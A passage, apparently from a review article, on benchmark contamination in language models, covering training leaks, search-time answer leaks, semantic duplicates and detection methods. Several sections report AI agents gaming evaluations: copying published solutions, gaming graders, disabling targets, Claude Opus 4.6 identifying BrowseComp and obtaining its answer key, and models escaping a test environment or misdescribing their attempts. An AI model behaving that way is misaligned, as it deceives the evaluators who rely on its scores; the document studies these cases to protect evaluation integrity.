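People who count training on similar material as contamination are concerned with how others read the score. Readers may take a high score on newly written word problems as evidence of mathematical reasoning. If the model instead matched each problem to a template, it may fail when a problem departs from the template, and the score has misled them. Angulo and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which models often failed once a problem had different names or numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. They also cite *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) as evidence that training on similar material can raise a score. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims in language model research, questions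 whether such tests are new. Researchers have no good way to compare test and training data beyond exact matches, so a "new" test may be too close to something in the training data to count as new. The critique mentions a finding that about 30% of the test samples in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data.

The argument against counting similar training problems as contamination is that people also learn from similar problems. A pupil who practises fifty problems about fractions of quantities and then solves the fifty-first has learned something without cheating. GSM8K includes training problems for the same kind of practice. All machine learning relies on test cases resembling training cases, and if resemblance were contamination, the only clean test would be one for which training was no help. Developers can remove a leaked problem from the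 training data, but removing every text with a similar pattern would also remove the material from which models learn arithmetic. And for someone who wants a model to solve ordinary word problems, the score accurately predicts performance.

The two sides could agree on every fact about a particular model and still disagree, because they have different claims in mind. A model that relies on templates can still solve school word problems of the usual kinds, but it may not be able to reason mathematically. Angulo and colleagues write that direct, derivative and temporal contamination inflate a score, whereas distributional contamination changes what the score measures. They admit that distributional contamination is hard to separate from a general failure of construct validity. It seems clearer to treat it as such a failure, because "contamination" suggests that something got in that a more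 careful developer would have kept out, which is not the case here.

To test whether a model relies on patterns, Angulo and colleagues ask the evaluator to choose, before scoring, changes that should leave the required ability the same, such as new names and numbers, and then to report the scores on both the original and the altered items. On 500 items with scores near 80%, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. A larger gap is evidence that the model relies on patterns but doesn't prove it, since the altered items may be harder, as when new numbers turn short multiplication into long multiplication. The lack of a gap doesn't rule out reliance on patterns, because the model may have trained on altered versions as well.

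### Answers found during the test

Acquired contamination, by contrast, can affect a benchmark that was clean at release. Whether it occurs in a particular run depends on the model, its tools and its internet access, so only whoever ran the test, rather than the benchmark's makers, can vouch for the score.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of contamination in search agents, which look things up on the web before answering. Benchmarks are on the web, often as copies that third parties have uploaded with the answers included. Han and colleagues gave three agents from the company Perplexity the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging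 Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

Agents found answers online for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions, depending on the agent. On HLE, they did better on these contaminated questions than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. In at least one transcript, an agent replaced its own answer with the one it found.

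Even if the fall was 15 percentage points, it would lower the overall HLE score by only about half a point, because it applies to just 3.4% of the questions. The method could detect only part of the problem, because it recognised copies by their web addresses and only on one site. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA dropped, which suggests that later pages elsewhere were helping too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the date filter depends on information that many pages lack. They also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and these agents almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face.

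Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also examined the contents of the retrieved pages. They distinguish search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its context without the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. A judge model classified whether a page revealed the answer. On one benchmark where people checked its classifications, it found 83.3% of the real cases and produced no false positives. The main experiment ran one open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The shares in the middle column below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

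| Benchmark | Questions | Agent retrieved the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

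Older exam questions leaked most, probably because revision sites have been copying them for years. When the agent found an answer, it usually used it. On MedMCQA, its tentative answers were correct 19% of the time before it found the answer and 79% right after. The first figure is low partly because turns with no answer counted as wrong.

The table also shows that leaks explain only a small part of the gain from search. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, but it returned leaked answers for fewer than 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the questions right when it had retrieved the answer and about 85% of the others. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, leaked answers added about 2.5 of the 15 points gained from search.

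Wang and colleagues report a higher maximum inflation of 4% on the HLE questions. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where its search returned no link to a benchmark. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and the agent found an answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. The same subtraction on MedMCQA gives a negative number, because the agent did better than average on questions without such links. The 4% is therefore weak evidence of inflation, and a more careful comparison is between questions with and without a retrieved answer.

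A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily raise the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leakage had little room to raise the score. (Training may have contributed to the 97%, since MedQA has been public since 2021.) Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't prevent leakage if the questions came from those sources. A third agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the medical literature database PubMed, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

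### Leaks in the test environment, and other forms of cheating

An agent can sometimes find the answer to a task without the internet, in the files it works with. Somebody may have forgotten to remove the answer, or the task may come from a real project whose later history is still in the files. CAISI once found the solution to a task in a configuration file in one of its own tests.

Hamin and Edelman reviewed CAISI's old test records to see how often agents had benefited from cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how language models scored each transcript against a list of known forms of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, because there were too many transcripts to read by hand. People then checked every reported success.

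Successes were rare. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of the records showed an agent solving the task with a published solution. GPT-5 did this three times and the older model o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 0.1%, from two tasks on which o3 had read a later version of the code. Grader gaming accounted for another 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified and for 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. In the CVE-Bench cases, agents disabled the target without using the flaw being tested. Hamin and Edelman describe all these figures as lower bounds. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and no guess succeeded.

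Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate can't be compared with the CAISI figures to show a trend, because it covers attempts, and AISI counts any action outside the rules or scope of the task, including attacks on systems unrelated to the answer. AISI reads the transcripts before publishing a score and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published results. It also found that asking the model is a poor check, because models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time.

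### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

The case that drew the most attention to the problem involves BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. BrowseComp tests search, so an agent may legitimately find an answer in an obscure document, but not by finding the benchmark's own answers. In at least one run, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the protected answer key. The short account in OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) is AI-generated and gives little detail, but Anthropic's own corrections confirm that the model had reached some answers by unintended means.

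In March 2026 Anthropic searched its BrowseComp transcripts again with an improved detector. In the best single-agent run, the detector flagged three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, it flagged 11. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, Anthropic flagged nine more solutions in the single-agent run, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the multi-agent run, the agents still solved five of 11 flagged questions when they tried them again.

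Rerunning the questions is more informative than marking every copied answer wrong, which understates the model's ability because it might have been able to find the answer properly. Leaving all the copied answers in overstates its ability. The corrections are well under one point with either procedure. BrowseComp matters more because the model obtained answers that the benchmark's makers had protected than because of the size of the error.

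Stronger barriers can fail as well. As Angulo and colleagues recount, in July 2026 models under test left their test environment.

Evaluators disagree somewhat about what to do. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, reviewing transcripts and putting clear rules in the model's instructions, partly so that every model takes the test on the same terms. Angulo and colleagues refuse to count instructions as a control, because the result would then depend on whether the model obeys them. These positions are compatible if the rules serve only to define what counts as cheating. Evaluators need other evidence to establish that no cheating happened. That evidence is easier to get for acquired contamination than for the training-time kinds, because evaluators have the transcripts of their own tests, while the developer of a closed model may never reveal its training data.

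### What published evaluations disclose

Angulo and colleagues also checked how much evaluators report about contamination. They collected 41 documents and kept 38: twelve system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), nineteen papers introducing benchmarks, and seven reports by outside testers. Two people who had no part in designing the scheme read each document. They looked only at the first capability score in the main text and noted whether the document fully reported, partly reported or left out the controls for each type of contamination.

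Two of the 38 documents (5%) fully reported controls for direct contamination. None did so for derivative contamination, three (8%) did for temporal contamination, and three (8%) did for distributional contamination. Acquired contamination could apply to 21 of the documents, one of which fully reported controls for it. No document covered all five types, and none of the twelve system cards fully reported controls for any type.

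These rates reflect only reported precautions, and evaluators may have taken others without mentioning them. Looking at one score per document also misses anything written about the other scores. For example, in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and warns that contamination may have inflated it. The warning is useful even though it doesn't mention any control for contamination.

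The two readers often disagreed. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across the eight things they coded (the five types and three other features of the evaluation), kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One reader later recoded five documents and agreed with their own earlier codes at 0.84, so consistent coding was possible. Kappa can be low even when readers usually agree, if nearly every code is the same. For derivative contamination, the readers gave the same code 79% of the time, but almost all of those codes were "absent", and kappa was 0.00.

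That explanation doesn't apply to acquired contamination, where the coders agreed on 55% of the documents. Many of the disputes were about whether the model could reach any information beyond what it had learned in training, and so whether the category applied at all. One of the paper's authors, who had done none of the coding, settled the disputes. Depending on those decisions, the share of documents that fully reported controls for acquired contamination could have been anywhere from 0% to 45%. For derivative contamination, the share would have been 0% regardless, so the finding that no document covered all five types would still hold.

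## How much exposure to test items raises a score

Suppose that a model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly when they are new to it and 95% when it has seen them in training. If it has seen 20% of the questions, it will score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%, which is seven points too high. In general, exposure adds

inflation = c(s − u)

to the score, where c is the share of items that the model has seen, s is its accuracy on them, and u is the accuracy it would have had on the same items without seeing them.

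Nobody can directly measure u, the accuracy a model would have had on the leaked items without exposure, because the model has already seen them. Its accuracy on the unseen items can serve as an estimate, but this may be too low because the leaked items may be easier. For example, if 20% of the items leaked and a model scores 95% on those and 60% on the rest, its overall score is 67%. If it would have answered 90% of the leaked items correctly anyway, exposure has added only 0.2 × 5, or one point.

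Searching the training data for test items gives an estimate of c but not of s − u. A model that completes a test question word for word has probably trained on it, but *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) points out that even a verbatim reply doesn't show whether the model needed that exposure to get the answer right. Detectors that use a model's behaviour also estimate only whether exposure happened, not how it affected the score. To measure the effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in what they were exposed to and compare them on the same items.

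### Adding copies of a test set to the training data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran this experiment with MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems and worked solutions. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the copies replaced ordinary text, so contaminated models didn't train on more text than clean ones of the same size.

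One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest model's. Only the largest model's training data was big enough to include 3,162 copies, which make up nearly two thirds of it. These amounts are much larger than any developer would add by accident.

With 10 or fewer copies of the test problems in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than clean models did. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

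The researchers also measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the reference solutions, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. The loss can fall long before the model is able to write out a whole solution. For each number of copies R, they fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates the loss to the amount of computation C used in training:

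L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training on the same kind of data. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies, corresponding to the typical probability of each correct token rising from about 2.7% to about 97%.

Almost all of the models trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve is right, one copy of the test set lowered the loss more than an infinite amount of computation on clean text could have. This conclusion rests on extrapolating to infinite computation from five small models, using a curve with three free parameters. It also applies only to the loss. Models trained with one copy still solved almost none of the problems, so someone who looked only at benchmark scores would have seen no inflation.

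Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of data without adding more copies of the test. This lowered the loss on MATH for uncontaminated models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies were now a smaller share of the training data. Extra data began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

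Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similarly mixed effect. It lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more, because the heavily contaminated models forgot the memorised solutions faster than they learned mathematics. A developer might blame fine-tuning for a drop in score when memorisation had inflated the earlier score.

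### Why memorised solutions are fragile

To get a MATH problem right from memory, a model has to reproduce a solution that can run to hundreds of tokens. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 99%. If it samples at temperature 1, it reproduces a 100-token solution about 37% of the time (0.99^100), but a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces either solution every time.

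Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on at most 10 copies of the test items, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on problems with solutions of about 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at the t-th token of a solution by another curve, E + A·t^(−α), which falls as the model gets further into a text it has memorised. The probability of reproducing the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length, so the model is very unlikely to reproduce a long solution. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the probability falls more slowly but still approaches zero.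 If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum stays finite, and the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length. Raising the temperature acts roughly like lowering α, so a model that can recite long solutions at temperature 0 may fail to do so at temperature 1.

The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the other with only the numbers changed. Every model scored 0.04% or less on both versions, or at most two problems out of 5,000, even with up to 316 copies in its training data. The contaminated models had learned to recite the solutions without learning any usable mathematics from them. However, the clean models couldn't solve the problems either, so these models had little mathematical ability that extra exposure could improve.

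### Machine translation

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a similar experiment with larger models, which had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 325 billion tokens. They tested the models on translation and scored them in BLEU points, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference. The researchers first removed the roughly 10% of test examples that they found in the training data. They then trained a clean model, and continued training from intermediate versions of it with 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining test examples mixed in.

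The 8-billion-parameter model gained up to 30 BLEU points, and the smaller model about 9, when the copies contained both the original sentence and its translation. Copies with only the original or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. So a leaked question without its answer may have little effect on scores, at least in translation.

Because test examples are also good training material, the contaminated models might have become better translators in general. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues tested them on the following year's test set, which had not leaked. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the new one, so in the worst cases most of the improvement was specific to the leaked examples.

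The timing of the exposure also mattered. When all the copies came in one burst early in training, the score on German to English rose sharply, then fell by about 40% over roughly the next 100,000 steps. A late burst had a smaller immediate effect but a larger lasting one. Copies spread evenly through training caused the largest lasting inflation. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an even spread is also the most realistic case.

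For Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, which barely appeared in the rest of the training data, even 100 copies of the leaked translations had almost no effect, and scores stayed below 2 BLEU points. The models apparently needed some ability in a language before leaked translations could raise their scores. Kocyigit and colleagues used only one data ordering and one random starting point for each model size, so the general trends are more reliable than the figures for single languages.

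### The same task with and without exposure

Singh's experiment was designed to measure s − u directly. It used 2,048 new task families, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. In one kind of Python task, a function has to list the records whose value is at least some threshold, and the model must choose the threshold from 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private register links a code shown in the task to the right threshold. The task doesn't reveal this link, so a model that hasn't seen the register can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. A program inserts the chosen value into the function or query and checks the result on hidden data.

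Singh trained two adapters for each model and language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Adapter A trained on the register entries for half the families and adapter B on those for the other half. Both also trained on the same unrelated material. Every family therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. The quantity to be estimated (the estimand) is

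τ = the average over families of (accuracy of the exposed adapter − accuracy of the unexposed adapter)

Comparing each family with itself cancels out differences in difficulty. Both models have had extra training, so the comparison separates the effect of exposure from the general effect of fine-tuning.

| Model | Language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain, reworded task | Gain, renamed fields |
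|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Every 95% interval excludes zero. The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. When he renamed the tables and fields, smaller gains remained in two of the four cases.

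The direction of the effect is well established here, but its size depends on the design. Each exposed family appeared 64 times in training, in two formats. But Singh applied the adapters at a scale of only 0.28 to 0.44, which weakens their influence, and sampled Gemma's SQL answers at a temperature of 1.8. With other settings, the gains could have been much larger or smaller. Each half of the families had only one adapter, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The tasks also test only recall, whereas on an ordinary benchmark a model can often work out the answer, which leaves less room for exposure to raise the score.

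### Rephrased items and the filters that miss them

Developers try to prevent this kind of inflation by decontamination, which means removing training texts that match test items. They usually find matches by comparing strings. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 words in a row that also occurred in a test item, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for matching stretches of 50 characters.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily reworded test items can get past a string filter. They had a strong model reword each item until the filter found no match. In one GSM8K problem, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day" and breakfast became a "morning meal", but the numbers and the calculation stayed the same.

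Small models trained only on reworded test items scored much higher on the original tests. Llama 2 13B went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. CodeLlama 13B, a related model for programming, went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU brought Llama 2 13B to 80.9% on the English original. The exposure was extreme, with 16 passes through the test material on MMLU, so these figures show what is possible rather than what usually happens by accident.

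String filters can also remove too much. Two unrelated algebra questions may both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", so a filter will match them. Yang and colleagues proposed searching for training texts similar in meaning to test items, then using GPT-4 to check whether each one was a reworded test item. They found matches for 8% to 18% of HumanEval in two large public training sets, and for 12.8% of it in a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 had written without being asked to copy the benchmark.

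### Semantic duplicates in a real training set

Reworded test items are one kind of semantic duplicate. A semantic duplicate is a training text that is worded differently from a test item, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports the largest search for semantic duplicates so far. The researchers searched the published training data of Olmo 3, including a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

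The researchers first used a model to convert every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then picked out the training texts whose embeddings were closest to each test item's. A judge model decided which of these were semantic duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it had flagged.

Researchers found at least one duplicate in the training data for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder competition tasks. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained different code that did the same thing.

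Both percentages depend on how reliable the judge was. In a hand-checked sample, it wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, and the researchers gave it up to 500 candidates per item, so occasional errors could give many items a false duplicate. Such errors can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled candidates there were duplicates. The CodeForces result is less certain, since the search confirmed only 1,150 pairs for 468 problems. The researchers consider both figures too low, because the judge also missed some real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

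The 100% figure is also partly due to how elementary MBPP's problems are, since any large collection of Python code will contain a function that flattens a list.

Published decontamination methods caught very few of the duplicates.

| Filter | Removed for CodeForces | Removed for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
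| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the filters, because Olmo's developers had already removed whatever their own string matching caught. But a string filter would probably do poorly anyway, since semantic duplicates share few strings with the test item. When the researchers surveyed what developers had disclosed about decontamination, every specific method was a form of string matching. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentioned a semantic filter but didn't describe it.

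Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, probably in part because of the copies. Olmo's developers have since fixed the mistake.

### Gains on items without duplicates

The same researchers tested whether training on duplicates of some benchmark items also raises a model's score on the others. Their main test used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, each a long story with two suspects. They wrote duplicates of half the mysteries, changing the story but keeping the underlying logic, and trained Olmo 3 on these duplicates and solutions by Claude Opus 4.5.

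Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose just as much on the half without duplicates. Training on texts whose embeddings were merely close to MuSR's barely changed the score. Some of the improvement came from the quality of the worked solutions, since scores were four to five points lower when the teacher was a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini.

Other benchmarks gave different results. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied items and 2 on the others, while semantic duplicates raised it by 9 and 7 points, respectively. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't raise accuracy, and one heavily altered version lowered it by almost 9 points.

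A further experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP item, and applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, either clean or with 500 replaced by duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. The contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the clean ones on the other 125 mysteries.

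| Model | Clean training | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The result for Olmo is the weakest. After five passes through the data, its clean and contaminated versions scored the same, and part of the final gap arose because the clean version got worse. The results for the two Qwen models are steadier. But the "natural rate" of duplicates is probably higher than MuSR items would have in ordinary training data. The rate comes from elementary programming exercises, which are much more common online than murder mysteries of this type, and because all 125 items had duplicates at once, 5% of the training examples were duplicates of MuSR.

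The researchers call the pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains reach other items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that gains reach other items is fairly good, but the evidence that they stop there is weak because the control benchmarks were poor. For MuSR the control was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. The score stayed flat, but a test that is far too hard for a model can't show whether the model has improved a little. The control for the logic puzzles was a set of science questions. Only HumanEval, the control for MBPP, closely matched its benchmark and wasn't too hard for the model. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like ordinary learning than shallow generalization.

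Because of these gains, even a perfect list of the leaked items wouldn't be enough to correct the score on a mixed benchmark. Suppose the model with 60% on unseen items would have scored only 50% on them if its training data had contained no duplicates of the other items. Comparing seen and unseen items would then suggest an inflation of seven points, but if the leaked items are as hard as the rest, the actual inflation is 67 − 50 = 17 points.

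### A model trained on rephrased GPQA questions

In July 2026 such a leak came to light in a newly released model. Soofi-Team's *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium trained between 24 March and 13 May 2026. The team had deliberately included reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks to teach the model the test format. These were supposed to come only from the benchmarks' training questions, but after the release, outsiders found reworded test questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in the published data, in English and in German translation.

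The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) summarises the explanation in version 3 of the team's report. Hugging Face stores all of GPQA's questions under the default label "train", although the benchmark has no training set. The team's program selected questions by label, so it took the whole test. An audit found three more benchmarks with the same problem, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

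During training, Soofi S's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points, without a sudden jump and much as its scores on other tests did. The leaked questions' share of the 11-point rise is unknown because there is no otherwise identical model trained without them. The Decoder's original article reported that Soofi S beat an Nvidia model with the same architecture by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond and attributed the lead to the German-heavy training data, an explanation that can no longer be relied on.

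The consortium dropped GPQA and recalculated the overall results for all 16 models in its comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. It now checks its training data against the test questions instead of relying on labels. Outsiders could not have searched the data if it had been secret, as it is for most leading models.

### Why rewording removes the gain in one experiment only

In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of exposure disappeared as soon as the wording changed, but it persisted in the experiments by Singh and by Yang and colleagues, and in *Soft Contamination*. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflicting results.

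| Experiment | Model size and stage of exposure | Trained on | Tested on | What the model could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34M to 344M parameters, pretraining | Original problems | Reworded problems | The exact text of a long solution |
| Singh | 7B and 31B, fine-tuning | Original tasks | Reworded tasks | The value that goes with a code |
| Yang and colleagues | 7B and 13B, fine-tuning | Reworded items | Original items | An answer or a method |
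| *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* | 7B to 9B, fine-tuning | Items with the same logic | Original items | A method or a way of reasoning |

Size probably matters because a model has to recognise that two differently worded problems are the same before it can apply the answer from one to the other. A model with 344 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, may not be able to do this for competition mathematics. The larger models could already handle English, arithmetic and some programming before they were trained on the test items. Kocyigit and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they didn't test their models on reworded items. When they put the original sentences and the translations into the training data as separate texts, the 8-billion-parameter model benefited more from having both than the smaller model did, which suggests that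 it was better at connecting them.

The stage of training matters too. Fine-tuning comes last, so less later text dilutes the effect, and test items make up a larger share of the data than they would in pretraining. This could explain larger gains, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gains would persist when the items are reworded.

The most important difference may be what the model had to remember. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to write out a long solution, and a change in the opening words could cause errors from the start. Singh's reworded tasks kept the same code and the same correct value, so a model that had learned the link between them could use it however the rest of the task was phrased. Those gains are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can apply a memorised solution to a new version of a problem. The MuSR experiment is better evidence, because the stories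 changed and the gains extended to mysteries with different solutions.

So the results don't contradict each other, but nobody has shown which of these differences matters most, because no experiment has varied one while holding the others fixed. An informative experiment would add the original MATH problems to the pretraining data of a model with several billion parameters and test it on reworded ones. Until someone does that, a drop in score after rewording is evidence of memorisation, but we can't treat the lack of a drop as evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

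### From small models to frontier models

The largest model pretrained in these studies had 8 billion parameters, and the largest fine-tuned had 31 billion. The leading models of 2026 have had far more training, including long periods of reinforcement learning, which none of the experiments was designed to reproduce.

Larger models gained more from each copy in both pretraining studies, but they also train on much more text, so each copy makes up a smaller share of it. Soofi S, which is not a frontier model, trained on about 27 trillion tokens. One copy of MATH would be about one part in 19 million of that, a share roughly 4,000 times smaller than in the training data of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model. If only the share mattered, it would take almost 400,000 copies to have the effect of 100 copies in their experiment. But larger models also need fewer repetitions to learn a text,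 and there is no reliable way to extrapolate from 344 million parameters to frontier models. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their thresholds may shift at larger scale.

The findings on temperature and solution length may not hold for stronger models either. They apply to models that reproduce a memorized solution token by token. A stronger model might memorize only the final answer or the key idea, and could then generate a new solution at any temperature.

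Because accuracy on seen items can't exceed 100%, the inflation formula limits the gain from exposure to c(1 − u) at any scale. A model that has seen 30% of the benchmark (c = 0.3) and would have answered 90% of those items correctly anyway (u = 0.9) gains at most three points. On a hard benchmark where it would have answered only 20% of them, the limit is 24 points. For a closed model, outsiders usually know neither c nor u. Some researchers estimate the inflation indirectly by writing new items to match an old benchmark, as GSM1k does for GSM8K. Others look for signs of exposure in the model's outputs.

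## Detecting contamination without the training data

Researchers without access to a model's training data can send the model text and read its replies. If the developer allows it, or if the model's weights are public, they can also get the probability the model gave to each token. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to these probabilities. From the replies and any available probabilities, researchers must infer whether test items were in the training data, how often, in what wording, and whether they raised the model's score.

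Detectors rely on four kinds of evidence: the probabilities of the words in a test item, the order of the items in the published file, the effect of showing the model other items from the same benchmark, and the model's scores on similar tests.

### Measuring how good a detector is

A detector gives each text a score, and a higher score means the model is more likely to have trained on it. Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three seen texts score 9, 6 and 4, and two unseen texts score 5 and 3. The seen text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

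A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 60% of seen items and 10% of unseen ones, and 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked. It will flag 30 leaked items and 95 clean ones, so about three quarters of its alarms will be false. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues recommend reporting what share of seen items a detector catches when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unseen ones (*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, 2021). Most of the earlier detectors they examined did poorly by this measure.

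Some studies rank single texts and others rank whole datasets, which is much easier, so their AUROCs aren't comparable.

### The least likely words

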